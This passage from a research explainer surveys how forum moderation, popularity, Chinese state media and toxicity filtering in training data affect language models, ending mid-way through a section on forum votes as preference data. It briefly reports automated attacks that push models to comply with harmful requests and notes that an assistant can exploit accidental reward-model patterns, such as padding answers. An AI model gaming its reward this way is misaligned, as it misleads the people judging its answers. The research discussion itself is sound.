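| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
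| Random posts from X | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage on every test, but random posts also caused much of that damage. The risk score after popular posts was 20.8 points higher than after ignored ones, but only 5.7 points higher than after random ones. The main comparison is between two extremes, since only about 3% of the posts were popular enough to count as junk and about 1% were long enough to count as control. Someone who built a dataset from popular X posts instead of a random sample would see a smaller difference.

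Ordinary web pages also raised the risk score, by 13.8 points. These models had learned to refuse harmful requests in post-training, and further training on almost any raw text seems to make them refuse less often. The safety result therefore partly reflects this general effect of further training.

The size of the effect also depended on the model. Compared with the control text, popular posts raised the risk score by 16.8 points for the smallest Qwen model, 7.4 for another and 1.2 for the third. Reasoning scores fell by 3.9 to 6.7 points in all three, compared with 14.9 for Llama 3.

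#### Was it the popularity or the length?

Xing and colleagues separated the two ingredients by selecting posts on length alone and then on popularity alone.

| Difference between junk and control text | Length only | Popularity only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −10.0 | −16.6 |
| Long texts | −16.9 | −13.7 |
| Risk | +28.6 | +6.4 |

Most of the rise in risk came from short posts, whether or not anyone had liked them. Popularity mattered more for reasoning. When Llama 3 failed a reasoning question after training on short, popular posts, it had usually answered without working through the problem first. A model may well learn to do this from posts that assert something in a dozen words.

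When the researchers ignored length, popular posts led to a risk score of 71.2 and posts with no engagement to 64.8. Oddly, random posts led to 83.1, well above both. Either posts with moderate engagement lead to the highest risk, or scores vary a lot from run to run, in which case the 6.4-point effect of popularity on risk could be noise.

Training on more instruction examples undid some of the damage. But even after 50,000 examples, ten times as many as in the main experiment, Llama 3's risk score was still 17.4 points worse than the original model's.

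#### The psychopathy score

The experiment attracted particular interest for its personality results, which seem to show popular posts giving a model a dark personality. ​The researchers used a test with multiple-choice questions about what to do in a described situation. This avoids asking a model to describe itself, which was the source of many of the problems that Meyer and colleagues found in personality questionnaires. The psychopathy scores were as follows:

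| Model | Before | After long, ignored posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Llama 3's psychopathy score rose by 73.5 points after training on popular posts. It also rose by 37.5 points after training on the control text, so about half of the increase was unrelated to popularity. The Qwen models showed no similar increase, and one model's score fell sharply after training on either kind of text.

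Llama 3's score also moved erratically when the researchers mixed the two kinds of text, which should not happen if the text instilled the trait steadily. The score was 39.7 with no popular posts, 29.4 when they made up half the text, and 74.1 when they made up 80%. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality instead of popularity, and the score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk, and 46.1 with junk alone.

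Llama 3's answers to the psychopathy questions changed, but its conscientiousness score stayed near 89 in every condition, so it had not started answering at random. Because only one of the four models was affected, the result is better evidence about that version of Llama 3 than about popular posts in general.

The changes in agreeableness were smaller but are more convincing. Llama 3 scored 75.6 before training, 75.3 after training on the control text and 64.3 after training on popular posts, so training alone made almost no difference. The three Qwen models also scored two to three points lower after popular posts than after the control text. These results are consistent with the popular posts being angrier and more negative in sentiment than the ignored ones, and with the finding by Goyal and colleagues that kind and polite comments were less likely to be popular on much of Reddit.

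### Chinese state media in the training text

A government controls far more text than any forum's moderators do, so its influence should be easier to detect. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for that influence in six linked studies, reported in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

The researchers began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. In the first study, they searched for overlapping passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

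The matches were concentrated in political text. Depending on the keyword, between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions overlapped with state media. Only 12% of matching documents came from identifiable government or news sites. Other websites had copied most of this text, so an audit that looked only at domain names would miss it.

The second study tested whether commercial models had learned the text. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. The GPT and Claude models they tested completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

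#### What 6,400 articles did to Llama 2

The third study is the only one of the six that altered a model's training. Waight and colleagues chose a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, partly because it had read very little Chinese. They gave copies of it up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years;
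- ordinary Chinese web pages that did not match either state collection.

Each copy then received the same training on English instructions. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on the other state-controlled news had a weaker effect. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflected "people's democracy".

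The model trained on ordinary web pages also gave more favourable answers, though the effect was smaller, and it still called China an autocracy. Censorship could have contributed indirectly by reducing criticism of the government on the Chinese web. But people also tend to write more warmly about their own country, and a model previously trained on hardly any Chinese text might change in many ways when trained on more of it. The difference between scripted news and the other two kinds of text is better evidence, because the language and the amount of training were the same.

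The effect was strongest in Chinese but spread to other languages. Answers in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, changed more than answers in Korean, and English answers changed a little. The researchers repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1.

#### The same question in two languages

If commercial models had learned from state media in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, which had been translated so that they couldn't tell the original language. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

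With a language model as the judge, the figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so the gap was wider in each company's larger model. The fifth study found the same pattern using questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, such as Hungary and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its national language were to its government, compared with answers in English. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the national language.

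These audits can't identify the cause on their own. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models take their most left-libertarian positions in English and more centrist or right-leaning ones in languages such as Turkish and Romanian, so the language of a question also affects answers on subjects other than the government. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its choice of training text, its languages and its moderation of the model's answers, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences. Waight and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing questions about a country with questions about other countries. They accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media best explains the results of all six.

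Governments can also regulate models directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes restrictions that companies apply under government orders from biases inherited from training text. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions that Waight and colleagues compared, in both Chinese and English. Chinese law applies to DeepSeek but not to OpenAI, so a gap that large probably reflects more than a difference in web text.

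The audits used models from 2023 and 2024. When the article came out in 2026, the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on the newest models, and the main results held. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed a much larger share of the state-media phrases than the older ones.

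### Removing text and writing it

A forum moderator can only remove text, while the Chinese state also produces it and can have many newspapers print the same article. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language with little other text in the corpus. Few forums meet even one of these conditions for a whole language.

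Moderators who remove 2% of a forum's comments can't increase any other view's share by more than about one-fiftieth of its size, but a publisher has no such limit. The third study is therefore good evidence that adding text with one slant can change a model, but it gives no estimate of what removing text would do.

#### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), an older study, comes closer to testing the effect of removing content. It compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, a similar site that operates inside the country. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, requires editors to register their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive pages. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page about the protests of June 4, 1989, the site returned an error.

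They did not train language models. They used word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. Other researchers had already made embeddings from each encyclopedia with the same software. For every word of interest, Yang and Roberts calculated

score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

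and then compared the average scores for a group of related words, dividing the difference by the standard deviation. They did this with two lists. The first contrasted words for stability and prosperity with words for chaos and decline, because Chinese propaganda often associates the first with the Communist Party and the second with Western democracy. The second was a general list of positive and negative words. In the table, a negative number means that Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

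| Subject | Stability or chaos | Positive or negative in general |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Dissidents and others it denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The results for the Party and democracy are consistent across both lists. Freedom was closer to words for chaos in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but not more negative in general.

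The row for dissidents is the most informative about the effect of removing content. Yang and Roberts had expected Baidu Baike to be hostile to dissidents, but on the general list it was slightly more positive than Wikipedia. They think Baidu Baike contained too little about dissidents for the software to learn any clear association. Although Baidu Baike is about 16 times larger, Wikipedia had more links to 12 of the 18 dissidents. Deleting text about a subject may therefore leave a model with no clear association, rather than the negative one it would learn from hostile articles.

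The differences carried over when Yang and Roberts trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was nearly identical, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of classifier. But the Baidu Baike versions rated headlines on freedom, democracy and protest more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did. One labelled as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, while human readers and the Wikipedia version labelled it positive. The bias was smaller in the best classifier than in the simplest one, and about a third as large for headlines about freedom.

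Yang and Roberts say they can't isolate the effect of censorship. The two encyclopedias have different editors, who live under different governments and have access to different information. Even if no one had reviewed edits, people writing under their real names in China might have avoided the same subjects.

### From small training runs to full pretraining

All of this evidence comes from conditions that differ from the pretraining of a large model. In the experiment with X posts, each model was trained on 1.22 million tokens. In a corpus the size of Dolma, which has three trillion tokens, the same posts would make up about one token in 2.5 million. They had a visible effect because they were the only text in that stage of training, were repeated three times, and came near the end of training.

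Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the training text is a problem in their experiment. Models tend to lose some of what they learned earlier as they train on new text, so the last documents have a disproportionate influence. Developers do sometimes train on selected text at a late stage, as in the midtraining of Olmo 3, and the small experiments resemble that stage more than the main stage of training.

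The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes in response to each batch of text. Xing and colleagues found that after training on popular posts, the long-text score was 71.0 at the usual rate, 87.6 at a rate ten times lower, and 11.6 at a rate ten times higher. At the higher rate, even the control text lowered the score to 40.3. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

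A model trained only on right-wing subreddits can reduce its errors by becoming more right-wing in every context. If the corpus also includes left-wing subreddits, the model predicts better by learning which opinions go with which kind of page. This fits Marks and colleagues' account of base models. In a mixed corpus, a community's text might therefore have little effect on a model's default opinions but still teach it precisely how that community talks.

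Small runs might also understate the effect. The models that Feng and colleagues used had already formed leanings that proved hard to shift, while a new model has none to overcome. Jiang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on only partisan tweets, and it still matched the survey on about 27 of the 30 names. That is the only experiment here in which a model was trained entirely on one community's text, and the model was tiny and went through the tweets ten times in training. Other researchers have added text from 4chan to a corpus from the start of pretraining, but they studied toxicity more than opinion.

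None of these experiments compares a model trained on a forum's unmoderated text with one trained on the same text after moderation. The text from the partisan subreddits had already been moderated. The popular and ignored X posts differ in how readers responded, and the two encyclopedias differ in far more than their rules.

Xing and colleagues' results suggest that such an experiment might find little effect. When short, popular posts made up 20% of the text, Llama 3's risk score was 68.6, compared with 68.0 with the control text alone, and its long-text score did not change. Even on the strictest subreddit that Ye and colleagues studied, moderators removed only about a fifth of comments. But the smallest Qwen model's risk score rose nine points when popular posts made up the same 20% of the text. Removed comments are also quite different from popular posts. A few slurs or jokes in a thread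 might change how a model continues that kind of thread without affecting any of these test scores.

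## Does leaving out objectionable text make a model better behaved?

Leaving abusive text out of a corpus makes a base model write less abuse, but it doesn't reliably make the finished assistant safer. In some experiments, models trained on such text were easier to steer away from producing it afterwards. Almost all of this research concerns toxic or dangerous text, which is only a small part of what moderators remove.

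Developers commonly filter harmful text out of training data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to this filtering, from word lists to classifiers, though recent reports tended to give few details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still lists filtering of sexual and other harmful content among its developers' safety measures.

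### Two predictions

The argument for filtering is that a base model learns to write like the text it is trained on. If that text contains few insults, the model should rarely produce one.

The case against is that a model may need to recognize abuse in order to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction among its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. The researchers measure this as

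entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if concept i overlaps with no other concept and 1 if it lies along the same line as one. If "toxic" overlapped heavily with "informal", for example, pushing a model away from toxicity would also make it stiffer.

The researchers first tested this on a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn. Patterns that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell towards that of the other patterns as the researchers added more examples of them. If toxicity behaves the same way in a real model, thoroughly filtering the corpus would leave the concept of toxicity entangled with other concepts.

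### Less toxic text, less toxic output

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested the first prediction. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents that scored high on Perspective API, a classifier trained on people's ratings of forum comments. The changes below are relative to a model trained on all the documents.

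| Documents removed | Text left | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output. It also made the model worse at recognizing toxicity and answering questions, though by much less. C4's original word blocklist cut toxic output by 25.6% and removed 21% of the text. A less strict classifier filter achieved almost the same reduction while removing a third less text.

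Longpre and colleagues point out that less training text could explain the lower question-answering scores. But removing the least toxic 8% of the text improved both abilities, so the amount of text can't be the only factor.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that controlled for the amount of text removed, using small models and a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. In this experiment, the drop in performance came from having less text, while most of the reduction in bias came from removing toxic text in particular.

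Filtering text by quality is a poor substitute for filtering it by toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues removed the text least similar to Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites, toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. Books may partly explain the increase, because they score well on quality but contain a lot of profanity and sex. However, removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic output by about 10%, so some of these changes may be noise.

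### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues tested the second prediction by pretraining Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. They used C4 as clean text and added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, raising their share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

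The researchers tested how well the models represented toxicity using 8,960 statements that people had rated as toxic or not. They recorded the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the small components that pass information between words. They then trained a simple linear classifier for each head on four-fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, but more heads also reached unusually high accuracy, and these are the useful ones for steering.

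Steering shifts the activations of the 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Both sets of prompts tend to draw out toxic replies. Perspective API scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 100. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general ability.

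| Corpus | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
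| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, as expected from the simple argument. With weak steering it was less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. The advantage is less clear at higher strengths, where steering did more damage to the 4chan model. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model scored far better than the clean one on the first set of prompts and slightly worse on the second.

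Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10%, then rose, but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan text. The best share was similar for DPO, a common form of post-training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity after DPO was 29.7 with no 4chan text, 13.0 with 10% and 16.0 with 20%. With training on example conversations alone, toxicity fell only from 28.0 to 25.8 at best.

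Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated text designed to make them comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained on data containing 10% 4chan text. With only 200 requests, this difference could be due to chance.

These results don't show that developers should stop filtering. A tenth of the corpus is a very large share for one of the web's harshest forums, and the best proportion may be different for larger models. The political opinions in the posts may also have shifted the models' politics, but the researchers measured only toxicity and general ability.

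### Rewriting harmful text

Other researchers want to keep the information in harmful text but change how it reads. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They then gave every model the same safety training, followed by training on maths problems, because later training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. Finally, they tested how often each model complied with harmful requests.

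| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals written from pages rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Li and colleagues make a similar argument.

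The improvements further down the table are harder to interpret, because the researchers also added new text with a moral message. In one example, they turned a page displaying a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The new page keeps the facts but changes the speaker and purpose. The refusals go further by showing the model exactly the behaviour that the test rewards. These rows are good evidence for adding such text, but they don't show that leaving out the original pages was harmful.

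A lighter form of rewriting changes only the toxic passages in a corpus. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model find and rewrite these passages, and found that models trained on the result were less toxic. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) proposes a similar use of a general-purpose model. In the BabyLM experiment, however, rewriting the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriter, a Llama model, introduced its own style and biases.

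In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of a 600-billion-token run, then added rewritten pages and refusals for the remainder. With ordinary text generation, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. Average scores on ability tests differed little, from 35.6% to 37.2%. This supports the earlier finding about filtering, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the two teams overlap and used the same datasets. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on ordinary unfiltered text.

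#### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering works better at removing dangerous knowledge than at preventing bad behavior. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats left models without that knowledge, even after people tried to train it back in. The paper contrasts this with filtering's weak results against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. One plausible reason is that a model can't easily work out a laboratory procedure it has never read, but it needs no special knowledge to insult someone.

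The kind of harmful text may matter too. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that adding a small proportion of unsafe examples to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its rate of unsafe answers from 62% to 86% with one dataset and from 56% to 60% with another. Those datasets contain requests to chatbots, so the examples probably showed an assistant misbehaving, which is a more direct lesson in how an assistant should answer than an insult on a forum.

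### Keeping the text and labelling it

A third option is to leave objectionable text in the corpus and mark it. The model can then learn what such text looks like without treating it as the normal way to write.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a "good" or "bad" label before every sentence in a 3.3-billion-token sample of the Pile, according to a toxicity classifier. The model learned to predict both the labels and the sentences. When it was time to generate text, the researchers started with the "good" label, so that the model was estimating

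p(next sentence | earlier text, "good")

The model trained on text labelled for toxicity produced output with an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Filtering out toxic text gave the second-lowest score. The comparison was fair because the researchers repeated the remaining documents so that the filtered model trained on the same number of tokens. Labelling also preserved general ability better than most of the alternatives. Using labels only in the last 10% or 50% of training worked less well, and every model still became more toxic as an automated adversary improved its prompts. The models had only 124 million parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current models.

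Maini and colleagues tried a related method at a larger scale. They scattered a warning label through unsafe pages, then had the model consider several continuations at each step and discard the half most likely to lead to that label. About 8% of harmful requests then succeeded, compared with about 30% when they introduced the label only after pretraining. Sam and colleagues found that this method, unlike the other interventions, worked best when the labels were present from the start.

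Labels can be longer than a single word. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 replies from the Reddit forum r/changemyview that were both persuasive and toxic. During training, the prompt asked for a mean or harassing reply, so that request, rather than the model's own character, accounted for the rudeness. Four of the five prompt wordings tested lowered the model's later harassment score compared with an existing method.

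#### Web addresses, scores and removals as labels

A page's source can also serve as a label. Salesforce's 2019 language model, CTRL, was trained on text marked with its origin, including web addresses and codes for particular subreddits. In a 2025 experiment, Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each page's web address before its text for most of pretraining, then left the addresses out at the end so the model could work without them. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model less likely to write harmful text.

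A model that sees "r/AskHistorians" before a thread can learn the combined result of that forum's rules, votes and habits, and nobody has to judge individual posts for this to work. A web address that names only Reddit would group that forum with thousands of others.

The good and bad labels in the experiments by Korbak, Maini and Sam and their colleagues came from classifiers, not from moderators or voters. The same method would work with a forum's own decisions, so that a model learned

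p(comment | thread, "kept") and p(comment | thread, "removed")

Vote scores would be easy to use. LLaMA's training text already included Stack Exchange answers sorted by score, and that order acted as a weak label. Removed text would be harder to use, because a model builder would need copies made before moderators took it down, like those Chandrasekharan and colleagues used.

Reddit's bans have helped train a filter. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* includes an audit of HateBERT, a classifier that was further trained on posts from subreddits Reddit had banned for abuse. The ban is a rough label because it covers every post in the subreddit, abusive or not.

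### A toxicity filter is not a moderator

Ordinary moderation on Reddit changes the amount of offensive text very little. At the rates Ye and colleagues measured, it lowers the share of comments containing something offensive from 20.15% to 20%. In the strictest subreddit in their data, the share would fall from 21.7% to 20%, assuming offensive comments were as common among its removed comments, and among its surviving ones, as on Reddit overall. The smallest step in the 4chan experiment, from 0% to 5%, was a bigger change. Moderation could still have a larger effect by closing whole communities or discouraging people from posting abuse.

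Toxicity filters also remove text that many moderators would leave alone. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* reports that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Moderators of a support forum for transgender people would have little reason to delete most such sentences, but a filter can discard them later.

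Combining filters can change the effect again. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the same word list removed 4.2% of sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men. A quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit removed 33.1% of the sentences mentioning Western women and 44.6% of those mentioning Western men. Because the quality filter removed so much more text, using both filters would probably leave a higher proportion of sentences about women than before.

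Most of what moderators remove has no equivalent in the toxicity experiments. Repetitive posts probably matter least, because dataset builders remove duplicates anyway. Off-topic remarks and jokes are objectionable only in a particular thread. If a builder separates replies from their threads, as Soldaini and colleagues did for Dolma, even labeling a joke "removed" would teach the model little about why it was out of place.

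A developer wants a model to recognize abuse but not write it, whereas a model that discusses politics should be able to both recognize and express minority opinions. Leaving out dissenting posts could therefore make these opinions rarer in the model's output and leave the model with a poor representation of them. Baidu Baike's thin coverage of dissidents may have had the second effect on the word embeddings that Yang and Roberts studied. But Li and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to anything other than toxicity, and adding dissent back to a moderated forum might work differently from adding 4chan to C4.

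## Does post-training override what the source communities supplied?

Companies choose the examples and judgments that turn a base model into an assistant, but experiments suggest that this post-training only partly overrides the influence of forum rules and votes. It can quickly change a stance that its data addresses, but some dispositions from pretraining survive. Forum votes can also influence post-training itself, because developers have used them to teach models which answers people prefer.

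### How quickly examples change a stance

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning the model to imitate the answers in example conversations. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through this stage. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each at regular points in training. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

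The researchers compared two popular sets of training examples, neither of which was meant to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model wrote. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point, but raised that of a supportive answer by 15 points. The examples had similar leanings, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat text was neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca text was supportive.

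This is good evidence for the objection, since the same base model acquired different stances from different examples. But Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text, so their results can't show whether models pretrained on different corpora would end up with the same stances.

The next stage usually trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from training on two standard datasets of such pairs as minimal, although some were fairly large. On climate change, one training method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 points and another by 20. On abortion, no method changed the probability of any stance by more than 13 points. The researchers think the changes were limited because the two answers in a pair usually differed in style rather than stance.

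One experiment used pairs of answers created to take opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, direct preference optimization (DPO) increased the model's support by 53 points. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, left support unchanged. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

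### How a preference model works

A preference model, also called a reward model, predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers build and use one as follows:

1. Collect questions with two answers each, and record which answer people preferred.
2. Take an existing language model and replace its final layer with one that gives each answer a single number, called the reward.
3. Train it to give the preferred answer a higher reward than the other.
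4. Use the rewards to pick the best of several answers, or to train an assistant to write answers that earn higher rewards.

The third step usually relies on this formula, where r is the reward:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If a reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A. Because the model gives each answer only one number, it is hard to tell what it has learned to reward. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* that the model may pick up accidental patterns, which an assistant can then exploit. For example, if people happened to prefer longer answers in the training pairs, the assistant could earn higher rewards by padding its answers.

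In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The setting β controls how much the reward counts. Suppose the starting model expresses view A 65% of the time and view B 35% of the time. If both views earn the same reward, the split stays at 65 to 35, however long training continues. If the reward makes view B four times as likely relative to view A, the split becomes about 32 to 68. In the ideal case, this kind of training changes the balance only if the preference model favours one view. Real training only approximates the formula, and fine-tuning on examples has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

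### Votes as preference judgments

Paying people to compare answers is expensive, and forums already hold millions of votes. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, therefore added a stage in which a preference model learns from public websites before it learns from a smaller, more specific set of judgments. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, used three sources:

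| Source | "Better" text | "Worse" text | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Answer with a higher score, including a bonus if the asker accepted it | Answer with a lower score | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | Comment with more upvotes | Comment with fewer upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | Section after an editor reverted suspected vandalism | The vandalized section | 1.4 million |

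The Wikipedia pairs use a kind of moderation decision as a label. The preference model is trained on both the text editors removed and the text they restored, whereas an ordinary corpus would usually contain only the restored version. For Reddit, the researchers left out deleted comments and used only subreddits they considered high quality, such as r/science and r/AskHistorians.

The preference models were tested on judging summaries, choosing sensible continuations of a text and answering five sets of ethical questions. The extra stage of training on votes clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters when they had only 500 pairs of task-specific judgments to learn from. It helped less when they had 5,000 pairs, so the votes mainly helped the models learn from fewer task-specific judgments.

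Models did better on the later tasks if they had learned to label each text "good" or "bad" than if they had learned a site's exact ranking. The average advantage was 5% with 500 pairs and 2% with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that the model may have to unlearn a detailed ranking that conflicts with later judgments. They measured how well preference models judge text, not whether an assistant trained with one would adopt a forum's opinions.

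#### The Stanford dataset

Anthropic did not publish its Reddit pairs, but the Stanford Human Preferences dataset is public. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits where people ask for help or explanations, including r/askculinary, r/legaladvice and r/changemyview. The dataset includes a pair only if the preferred comment was posted later than the other and still scored higher.

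This rule removes much of the advantage of early comments, but it doesn't remove herding. The dataset's documentation cites the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on this point and cautions that voters might have chosen differently if they couldn't see the scores. The dataset's builders also chose well-moderated subreddits with rules against harassment and bigotry, so the votes cover only what those moderators had left up.

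A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs and some of Anthropic's data picked the preferred comment 72.8% of the time. A similar model's accuracy ranged from about 65% to 80% across subreddits. The documentation warns that a model trained on votes about cooking will be poor at predicting votes about cars, which suggests that such models learn a good deal about local tastes.

### Do developers still use votes?

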